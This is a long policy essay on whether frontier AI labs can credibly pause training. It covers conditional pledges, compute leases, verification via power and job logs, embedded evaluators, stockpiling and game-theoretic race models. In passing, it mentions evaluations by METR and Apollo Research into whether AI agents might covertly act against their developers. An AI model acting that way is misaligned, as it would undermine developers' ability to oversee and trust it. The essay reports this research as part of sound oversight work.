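In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Its main offer, quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), was that if companies' compliance could be checked, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

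This goes further than the Responsible Scaling Policy by covering a pause before any model has crossed a threshold. But "we expect that we would" is a prediction about Anthropic's own behaviour and commits it to less than "we will". The essay also makes the pause conditional on several well-funded labs in several countries stopping on the same terms, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic revised its policy a few weeks later, in July, and none of the five changes it listed added this offer.

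In the essay, Anthropic says it thinks stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to make decisions about AI. By November, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down. He presented Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary moves towards the laws he was proposing, not as requirements of the company's framework. He hopes to formalise them over time.

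Press reports can blur the difference between stopping training and stopping releases. When Amodei announced that the pretraining run was postponed, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

### The case for conditions and the case against

A promise to pause that depends on what competitors do can be reasonable. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful lab stops while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful lab loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

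The argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. A lab that stops training for six weeks still has its researchers, its best model and, if it kept them, its chips, so it can do more safety research than before. After a two-year pause, its models might be too far behind for its research to apply to the most dangerous systems. It may also have less influence on other labs. Amodei thinks a company's good practices spread to its competitors more powerfully when it is in the lead, though he says they still spread to some extent when it isn't.

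A company's small share of the total risk is also a poor excuse for continuing. Suppose four labs each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from four points to three. Each lab can truthfully say that most of the risk would remain if it stopped, but if all four continue for that reason, the total stays at four. To show that stopping would achieve nothing, a lab would have to argue that doing so would make each of the other three a third more dangerous. Anthropic's worry about the least careful developers suggests such an effect, but nobody has estimated its size.

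Stelling and colleagues raise a related problem. If companies measure their safeguards against each other's, one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues also cite the opposite view from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

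Critics of Anthropic's rewrite mainly worry about trust. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to coordinate. He asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic says it can't keep, but he credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the old policy. In November, Nolan described the AI safety community as once Anthropic's closest ally and now an increasingly vocal critic.

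Holden Karnofsky, who takes significant responsibility for the change, defended it on the day of the release in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

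The wording of the clause in version 2.2 supports Karnofsky, since a careful reader could have seen that competitors' behaviour might weaken the pledge. It's less clear that readers should have expected it to. A commenter on his post quotes an earlier description of if-then commitments, in which companies would delay development "if needed" to get their safeguards ready, and thinks it would be strange if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

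Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic at least published its reasons, which xAI and Google DeepMind didn't do when they loosened their own frameworks. An openly conditional promise is more useful to a company's competitors than an unconditional one it would abandon under pressure, because they can work out what they would have to do for the promise to apply. The current version doesn't make that easy, since Anthropic alone judges whether its lead is significant and whether everyone else's safeguards are strong enough.

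The law adds little pressure to keep a promise to pause. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the definition of a violation is still unclear. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks costs about $288 million, so the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of leaving them idle for about three and a half hours.

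In a roadmap dated 19 October, Anthropic planned to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the speed of research. It isn't clear whether the framework will bind Anthropic itself or only set out what it wants from lawmakers. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, roadmap goals are not hard commitments.

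## Whether outsiders can believe and check a pause

When a lab announces a pause, outsiders have little more than its word to rely on, because the law barely punishes a lab for breaking its own policy. They would have more reason to believe a lab that would lose a lot by breaking its promise, or that had given up the means to break it. They might also be able to check whether the lab's chips had stopped.

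### Costs and closed options

International relations scholars have long asked what makes a promise believable when no court can enforce it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply their answers to how the United States could convince other countries that it won't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two approaches. A country can send a costly signal, which means it accepts a loss when it makes the promise or would suffer one if it broke it. It can also give a foreclosure guarantee, which makes breaking the promise impossible. Their paper is about states, but a lab can use its compute for either approach.

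An owner that left 100,000 H100s idle for six weeks would lose about $288 million, whether or not it kept its promise afterwards. Idling is therefore good evidence that the lab isn't training on those chips now, but weak evidence that it won't next month. Patell and Guest also distrust sunk costs like this one because a state with aggressive plans has the most to gain from looking harmless, so it would gladly pay them. This matters less for labs, because a lab that really idles its chips does lose the progress it claims to be giving up.

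Other penalties fall only on a lab that breaks its promise, and the most familiar is a damaged reputation. The damage among customers seems small. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and it earned more in the third quarter of that year than in the whole first half. Its revenue might have grown even faster had it kept the promise, but there's no clear sign that it lost business. Staff may care more than customers do.

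A lab could make a stronger commitment by depositing money with a third party and getting it back only if it kept its promise. To deter a lab from cutting a six-week pause short, the deposit would have to exceed what the lab would gain by releasing its next model early, about $760 million in the earlier example. But a lab that expected its next model to do most of its research might give up several billion dollars to get it sooner. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, in which a cost that looks large today may look trivial to somebody who is about to become far more powerful.

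The people making the promise can also be replaced or change their minds. Google DeepMind got a new leader in August 2026. Musk had first wanted to keep SpaceX's lease to Anthropic short, but by then he had embraced renting out compute.

Courts can hold labs to a contract, which gives labs one advantage over states. A lab could promise another organisation not to train above a certain scale before a certain date, and put up a deposit that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. But American courts generally refuse to enforce penalties far larger than the harm a breach causes, so they might not make a lab forfeit a deposit of billions of dollars.

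### Giving up the chips or keeping them idle

A lab that rents its cluster and gives it back comes close to guaranteeing that it can't resume training. If it released 50,000 H200s and changed its mind a month later, it would have to find a similar cluster, sign a lease worth billions of dollars and spend weeks moving in. A lab that owned the same chips would only have to switch them on and load the last saved version of its model, which might take days.

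A pause by a lab that rents its compute is easier to believe, but rivals can then use the chips it gives up. If a lab that owns its compute leaves its machines idle, rivals can't use them, so its pause reduces frontier training by more.

It's hard for a lab to give up its cluster in a way that convinces outsiders the pause will last without also helping rivals, because both effects depend on how scarce chips are. In a shortage, the lab couldn't easily replace the cluster, so outsiders could expect the pause to last, but rivals would also want the cluster most and have the fewest alternatives. If chips are plentiful, rivals gain little from the release, but the lab could rent another cluster within weeks, so outsiders have less reason to expect the pause to last.

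The case for releasing chips also depends on how long the pause lasts. A six-week pause is a poor reason to release them, because the next tenant may sign for three years and keep them long after the pause ends. An early restart would also do limited damage, since the lab had promised to wait only six weeks. Over two or three years, outsiders have more reason to worry that the lab will change its mind. The lab also has more reason to do so, since leaving 100,000 H100s idle for a year would cost it roughly $2.5 billion in lost rent at November's price.

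A pause by a lab that owns its compute becomes more believable the longer the lab buys no new chips. If its fleet would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, after two years it has only 16 percent of the compute it would have had. The old chips could still serve customers, but the lab would struggle to rejoin the frontier with them.

The amount of compute a lab releases matters as much as the release itself. Anthropic has several suppliers, so returning 50,000 H200s to SpaceX would prove little if Anthropic could start its next run on Google's chips. Outsiders would need to know whether the lab had enough compute left for the training it had promised not to do.

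An owner also has options between keeping everything ready and handing it to a rival.

| What the lab does | Compute that reaches rivals | How soon it could train again |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the chips idle | None | Days |
| Removes part of the fast network between the chips | None | Probably weeks |
| Leases the chips for a fixed term to a company that doesn't train frontier models | Some, indirectly | When the lease ends |
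| Gives a rented cluster back to its supplier | Possibly a lot in a shortage | When it finds another cluster |

An owner could give some of its network switches to an outside custodian. This would rule out a large pretraining run but not inference, so the owner could keep earning money from the chips. It wouldn't prevent RL training.

A fixed lease would bind an owner more firmly. SpaceX couldn't have taken Colossus 1 back from Anthropic before the spring of 2027 without breaking its contract. A lease to a bank or a carmaker could bind an owner just as well, though it might still help rivals indirectly by freeing cloud capacity that the tenant would otherwise have rented.

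### What power and chip records can show

Electricity use is the easiest thing to check from outside. An owner that switched off 100,000 H100s for six weeks would save about $9 million on electricity. It could publish the bill, and the power company could confirm it. But a site that generates its own power may have no such bill, and a lower bill doesn't prove that the lab hasn't moved the work elsewhere.

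An electricity bill also doesn't show what the chips were doing, since a lab that switches them from training to serving customers uses about as much electricity as before. Changes in power use over time are more useful. In a pretraining run, the chips calculate and exchange results in step, so a large site's power use can swing by many megawatts within seconds, whereas customer demand rises and falls over the day. An outsider would need second-by-second readings to see the difference, and an operator could smooth out the swings with batteries. Daily changes in customer demand could also easily hide a smaller run, such as one on 10,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, which would use about a tenth of the power.

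The cluster's own software keeps much better records. It can log which job runs on each chip, how busy the chip is and how much data it sends to other chips. Chips in a pretraining run send one another far more data than chips answering customers' questions, so someone reading these logs can usually tell the two apart. But the lab controls the logs and could change them before showing them to anyone.

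Chips that recorded or limited their own use in a way the owner couldn't alter would let outsiders verify a pause. Patell and Guest discuss a family of designs called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which could stop chips from producing models with certain abilities. They cite an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop.

What outsiders have to check also depends on the kind of pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares several, and the simplest to check is one in which all compute serves customers, because inspectors only have to confirm that no chips are training or improving models. If the freed compute goes to safety research, they also have to confirm that the work really is safety research. A rule like Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is harder still to check, because only someone with access to the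 researchers' work can see which model they are using.

Even the simplest pause has loopholes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that a company could generate training data in advance. It could also sell inference to another company, which would generate the data and send it back. The proposal would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Company staff could still find ways to run models more efficiently during the pause.

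The hardest thing for a lab to prove is that it isn't training somewhere else. Patell and Guest see the same difficulty for countries, since ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of compute nationwide. A lab that owns its compute can't solve the problem by opening its own sites to inspectors, because owners also rent compute. Google could idle its own machines and train on the ones it rents from SpaceX.

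### Landlords as witnesses

If a lab rents its compute, the provider could serve as a witness to a pause. The provider knows how many chips it has delivered, whether the lab has returned any and, usually, how much power they use. It may also see how much data passes between the machines, even if it can't read the data. If the lab owns its compute, the power company, the chip manufacturer and any tenants each know part of this, but none of them sees how the lab itself uses its chips.

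A compute provider that competes with the lab it rents to could be an especially convincing witness to a pause, because it would gain from exposing a false one. Google rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it, but it is also a large investor in the company, so it would have a reason to protect Anthropic's reputation.

Several obstacles keep cloud companies from confirming that a lab has paused. One is that customers expect confidentiality, and a cloud company that reported on one customer might lose others. This is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, because a lab that wants people to believe its pause can give its cloud provider permission to confirm it.

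A bigger problem is that each supplier sees only part of the lab's compute. Amazon could truthfully report that Anthropic wasn't pretraining on Amazon's chips while Anthropic was pretraining on Google's. All the suppliers would have to report on the same dates, and if they shared the reports, each would learn something about a competitor's training schedule. An accountant could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the total.

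Cloud companies also have no obvious duty to tell anyone. The public terms of Anthropic's leases don't include one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes the infrastructure behind large training runs as largely unregulated and proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to compute. Under such a system, a cloud company might have to cut off a tenant as well as report on it. The think tank IFP makes a more modest recommendation, that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

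Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have asked its suppliers to confirm the pauses of 2026. A short statement from each large supplier about how many chips were idle, and for how long, would have given outsiders more information than either company did. Until a lab lets its suppliers share this information, renting compute does not help outsiders check a pause.

### Outside evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a lab with access similar to an employee's. Google and Meta, which own their compute, have already accepted a milder version of this. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, not how the companies used their chips.

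The summer's break-ins strengthened the case for giving outside evaluators closer access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also couldn't catch a lab breaking its pause, since it can train for months before it has a finished model to test.

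In September, Amodei pledged to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that month under which AI companies would work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

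OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether its models could covertly work against the company. METR will examine OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including saved versions of the model. The dates of those versions might show when the run stopped and started, but none of the published descriptions assigns an evaluator to check how OpenAI uses its compute.

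Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific claims about safety and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. A pausing lab could claim, for example, that it hadn't used more than 5,000 connected chips for pretraining since 1 November. Evaluators could check the claim against job logs, power readings and supplier bills, and interview the engineers who run the clusters.

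For now, the labs have a lot of control over what evaluators can find and report. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

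Money can compromise evaluators too. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the case could discourage the staff who would first notice a secret training run. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might even be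 enough to check how a company uses its compute, if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating.

### Other ways to bind an owner

No frontier lab publishes regular accounts of how many chips it uses for training, serving customers and safety research. Anthropic treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, understandably, since competitors could use it to estimate when the next model was coming. A lab could reduce that risk by publishing only percentages, three months late. It would still need an auditor, because otherwise outsiders would have to take the lab's word for the figures.

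An owner could instead assign part of its capacity to outside safety researchers. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies either to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the results and most of the code, or to donate that compute to safety nonprofits. The share would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would go wrong if companies misused all of it, and eventually rise to perhaps 25 percent. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but publication reduces the need to, because a company that used this compute to make its models more capable would fund the work alone and share the benefits with its competitors.

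Publishing so much might lead companies' researchers to test safety techniques on systems unlike the ones customers use, because the companies wouldn't want to reveal their best methods. Donating compute to nonprofits avoids this only if the nonprofits can get access to realistic models. It also binds the owner only if the nonprofits have a right to the chips until a fixed date. OpenAI already supplies Apollo Research with compute for its tests, but it hasn't given up a large cluster to do so.

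Leases could also bar the new tenant from frontier training, though none of the leases with public terms does so. To enforce such a ban, the landlord would have to check its tenant's workloads, which is as difficult as checking a pausing lab's. A limit on how many chips the tenant could connect for one job would be easier to enforce, because the landlord could build it into the network.

The most ambitious idea is escrow, in which an independent party holds something valuable until both sides have kept their promises. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A lab could do something similar by giving a trustee control of its data centre's power switches. The trustee would still need to know what the chips were doing, and the two sides would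 have to agree on when the lab would get control back.

| Device | Status at the end of 2026 | Main weakness for checking a pause | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | In place at Anthropic and starting at OpenAI | Published tasks don't include checking compute use | Anthropic; Mowshowitz |
| Published compute accounts | None from a frontier lab | Labs regard the figures as commercially sensitive | Anthropic |
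| Large clusters assigned to outside safety researchers | Proposal | The owner may be able to take them back | AI Futures Project |
| Leases that bar frontier training | No public example | The landlord must check the tenant's work | |
| Chips in escrow | Proposal, for states | Nobody knows how much would be enough, or when to return them | Patell and Guest |
| Chips with built-in limits | Under research | May take years to develop | Patell and Guest |

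### The stockpile problem

A lab that kept adding compute during a pause could keep its promise to stop training and still make up much of the lost time afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a lab that normally uses half its compute for capability research and whose total compute quadruples every year. If the lab starts its development a year late, it can repeat the original path at the original speed with only an eighth of its compute. If it again uses half, it goes twice as fast at each stage.

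The growth rate may be too high for a real lab. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's compute stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. The table applies the same equations to several growth rates. It assumes that development would take 18 months without a pause and that the lab pauses for the first 12 months.

| Growth in compute per year | Share of compute needed to repeat the original path | Speed at each stage if the lab uses half | How late it finishes if it uses half |
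|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12.5% | 2 times | 5.2 months |
| 2.5-fold | 20% | 1.6 times | 6.7 months |
| 2.2-fold | 23% | 1.5 times | 7.2 months |

Even at the slowest rate, the lab makes up almost five months of its 12-month pause. These figures depend on two assumptions: that research speeds up with the square root of compute, and that takeoff is fast, with AI doing more and more of the research.

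The extra compute could also make development safer. In the paper's safest example, the lab first devotes all its compute to safety research. It then follows the original path at the original speed and gives the remaining compute to safety research. The estimated chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, while customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. The result depends on safety research being productive enough, which nobody has measured.

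So outsiders need a promise about the restart as well as the pause. A lab could promise, for example, that for a year after resuming it would use no more compute for capability research than it did before the pause. Evaluators would have to keep checking after the pause ended. A lab that didn't want to make this promise could stop buying chips, but rivals would then get some of the chips it would have bought.

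### An agreement with a clock

The stockpile also makes it harder to respond in time if someone breaks an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing AI but continue safety research, where either might secretly resume advancing AI. The model concerns countries, not firms, and its numbers are illustrative.

One country starts six months ahead of another. The follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning closes about 11 percent of the gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it has less and less to learn as it gets closer.

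Now suppose that both countries stop for a year and the follower then secretly resumes. Its AI is no better than it was at the start, but its compute has quadrupled, so its own research goes twice as fast at each stage. It would catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months after a two-year pause. The visible gap hasn't changed, but the time left to respond has halved.

The effect is easier to calculate if the follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it. The number of months it needs to close a six-month gap is then:

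catch-up time = (12 / ln 2) × ln(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−*d*/12))

Here *d* is the number of months since the pause began, and 0.293 is the fraction by which research capacity was lower six months earlier (1 − 2^(−6/12)). The second term in the brackets halves every 12 months. Catching up takes 4.4 months at the start of the pause, 2.4 months after a year and 1.2 months after two.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would keep both countries honest. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. Monitoring might catch a cheat before it has caught up, and the other country would then resume too, so the cheat would get 1.0. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

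*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which means *p* has to be at least 32 percent. That is a surprisingly low requirement, and it only removes the incentive to cheat. A country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

With less time to catch a cheat, the countries must pay for more monitoring to reach 32 percent. They will do so only while the agreement still leaves them better off than racing.

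| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the follower could catch up in about 6.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. A two-month delay in restarting after a discovery would shorten the agreement to 10.9 months. If the countries also agreed to do the same safety research and could verify it, the agreement would be worth more to both and could last until month 25.5.

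The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as the other overtakes it, but in his simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would fall behind and still reach the most advanced stage first. The shrinking catch-up time is a more reliable result, because it follows from growing compute for any choice of payoffs.

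A lab that pauses alone has no partner whose cheating it must detect, and its reasons to restart are mostly commercial. But if it kept adding compute, outsiders such as a government that could order it to stop would have less and less time to respond to a broken pause. In the model, progress that would have taken a lab six months at the start of a pause takes 3.3 months after a year and 1.7 months after two. Checking the lab every four months would be often enough at first but not a year later. Outsiders' time to respond would also shrink if a lab rented its compute and kept taking delivery of new machines, but not if it gave up its chips and didn't replace them.

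## Whether rivals slow down too

A lab that pauses alone removes at most its own share of frontier training. If its competitors pause too, the whole field slows down and nobody trains on the freed chips. How rivals respond can therefore matter more than whether the lab owns its compute.

### A race between two labs

Suppose labs A and B each choose between pausing and training. The table shows how good each lab considers each outcome, counting revenue, its place in the race and the danger to everyone. The numbers are illustrative, and A's score comes first.

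| | B trains | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| A trains | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A pauses | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by training. The same is true for B, so both train and get 2 points each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used that term in July to describe the labs' position.

Suppose A rents its compute and gives it up when pausing, and B then trains on that compute. A's score for pausing alone falls from 1 to 1 − *ℓ*, and B's score rises from 4 to 4 + *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is the value of the leaked compute. The other three outcomes stay the same. If the labs choose once and at the same time, the leak doesn't change the outcome, because A was going to train anyway.

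It can make a difference if A moves first and B might follow. Suppose B keeps training if A does, but pauses with probability *q* if A pauses. A should then pause if

3*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *ℓ*) > 2, which means *q* > (1 + *ℓ*) / (2 + *ℓ*).

To estimate *ℓ*, suppose A loses one point by pausing alone because it falls six weeks behind. A then loses another sixth of a point for each week of head start that the leaked chips give B. The table uses the earlier estimates of two weeks if the leaked chips go to several rivals and eight weeks if they all go to one.

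| Head start B gets from A's chips | *ℓ* | A should pause if the chance of B following is above |
|---|---|---|
| None, because A keeps its chips | 0 | 50% |
| Two weeks | 0.33 | 57% |
| Eight weeks | 1.33 | 70% |

Leakage changes lab A's best choice only if A puts the chance of rival B joining the pause between 50 and 70 percent. At 30 percent, A should train even if it owns all its chips, and at 80 percent it should pause even if it has to give them up.

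The leak also makes B less likely to follow, because B gains more by continuing to train. If the labs face the same choice repeatedly, and each stops pausing for good once the other has trained through a pause, pausing is B's best choice only if the chance of another round is at least (1 + *ℓ*) / (2 + *ℓ*). An eight-week leak raises this minimum, too, from 50 to 70 percent.

Ownership matters most to a lab that is worried enough to prefer pausing alone to racing. A lab that scores pausing alone at 2.3 and racing at 2 would pause even if it were sure that B would carry on. A two-week leak lowers the 2.3 to just under 2, so the lab would then train instead, but a 4 percent chance that B would follow is enough for it to pause. After an eight-week leak, it would need a chance of about 51 percent.

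Real labs choose how careful to be as well as whether to stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the original model of this choice. Each team has a capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

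When two teams know each other's capability, the leader's highest workable safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between them. Above that level, the follower would do better by cutting corners to win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. That chance rises to 70 percent if leaked chips cut the lead to 0.15, and falls to 20 percent if the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity halves.

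Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Letting outsiders check a pause could therefore make rivals less careful if the check showed them how close the race was. A check limited to how a lab uses its chips would reveal less.

### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic made the best-known argument against a unilateral pause in *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 essay in which it offered to slow down if others verifiably did. It says a pause by one lab is "achievable immediately", but expects this to change which lab leads without starting the "wider deliberative process" it says is missing.

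Anthropic has two main concerns about a unilateral pause. The least cautious developers could catch up, which might leave everyone less safe. And a joint pause requires labs to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, and one lab can't create that agreement by stopping. Anthropic compares this to arms control and thinks AI is harder, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. It notes that the infrastructure and trust behind earlier treaties took decades to build.

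The strength of the argument about careless rivals depends on who is close behind, because losing the lead does little harm if the runner-up is about as careful as the leader. The argument about deliberation is weaker, because a joint agreement might need someone to start the discussion, and Anthropic doesn't consider whether a pause could do that.

Felstead uses the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter to argue that appeals achieve little. Tens of thousands of people signed its call for all labs to stop large training runs for six months, and no lab did. He thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Since no lab stopped, though, the letter doesn't show how rivals would respond to one that did.

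Most people inside the labs seem to want a joint mechanism. Their employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. That evening the public list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A day later the number had passed 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta (Shengjia Zhao).

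The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option to pause.

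The letter is good evidence that staff at competing labs share a worry, but weak evidence that a rival would pause if another lab did. Signing required little sacrifice, and the signatories addressed their main request to the government. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was partly a company position.

### The case for going first

The case for a unilateral pause depends on other people reacting to it. In an online discussion of Anthropic's June essay, a supporter imagined Anthropic stopping capability research for three months, putting all its resources into safety and letting outsiders verify this. Anthropic would also say publicly that labs risked building an AI nobody could control, and ask the other labs to join.

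The supporter expected a pause to bring public pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too", and to show governments that the danger was real. He also thought it might make the Chinese government, which has shown some willingness to regulate AI, more open to talks. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers might carry on, but he thought they couldn't catch up much in three months.

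His evidence was Anthropic's decision in the spring to hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. He credited that decision with prompting the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency to call for a national AI safety institute, which he wouldn't have thought likely before.

Critics thought Mythos was a special case. Anthropic had held the model back for a specific, easily understood reason, and banks with large security budgets had told the US Treasury that the model mattered. A pause over a vaguer fear, followed by a restart after little progress, might not send the same signal, and politicians might dismiss it as hype. A supporter of pausing replied that nobody would know exactly how control would be lost until it was too late, so waiting for a concern as clear as Mythos could mean waiting too long.

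Critics also objected to the timing. A lab can probably make such a dramatic gesture only once, and they gave it a very low chance of leading to a global pause in June. They thought it would work better later, when more researchers at more labs were worried, and that until then Anthropic could use its market share and credibility to push for regulation. The supporter doubted that staying in front helped with safety. He argued that if AI could solve the alignment problem, any leader would use it to do so, since no company wants to lose control of its systems, and that if the problem was very hard, it didn't matter which lab failed to solve it.

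That reply leaves out the cases in between, where a careful lab would succeed and a careless one would fail. Those are the cases where it matters which lab is ahead, and Anthropic's argument depends on them. The timing objection looks stronger than it did in June, because the summer's break-ins gave labs a specific reason to pause that outsiders could understand.

A signal is also weaker if outsiders can explain it another way. When OpenAI announced its August pause, some people online suspected it was an excuse for disappointing revenue. Others pointed out that the weak results predated the pause, so it couldn't explain them. But an investor may still prefer a company that is slow out of caution to one that is failing. Tech Trenches is similarly sceptical of Anthropic's autumn delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original November start date. Anthropic had presented the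 delay to investors as a risk and later to the public as safety leadership.

Amodei describes a different way to influence rivals, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some people join because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that after a few do, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. A pause could spread the same way if researchers chose employers because of it, though a rival would give up far more by pausing than by adopting most other practices.

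Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that applicants may name a practice just to please Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. His bigger objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which pushes others to race too. If Amodei is right that a company can still influence others from second place, a lab that lost its lead by pausing would keep some influence.

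The AI Futures Project thinks a pause could also influence China. Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a domestic slowdown wouldn't be enough. The proposal seems to cover the whole American industry, and one company stopping alone would be a much weaker signal to China.

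### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

The record is mixed on whether rivals slowed down after the unilateral pauses in 2026. It also can't show whether one lab's pause caused others to slow down, because the labs were all reacting to the same incidents and political pressure.

OpenAI announced its two-week halt in RL training on 18 August. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. Meta appeared to be speeding up that week, and PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic was still arguing in public that it didn't need to pause. It had probably already paused some of its own RL environments by then, but it hadn't told anyone, so this can't have put pressure on other labs.

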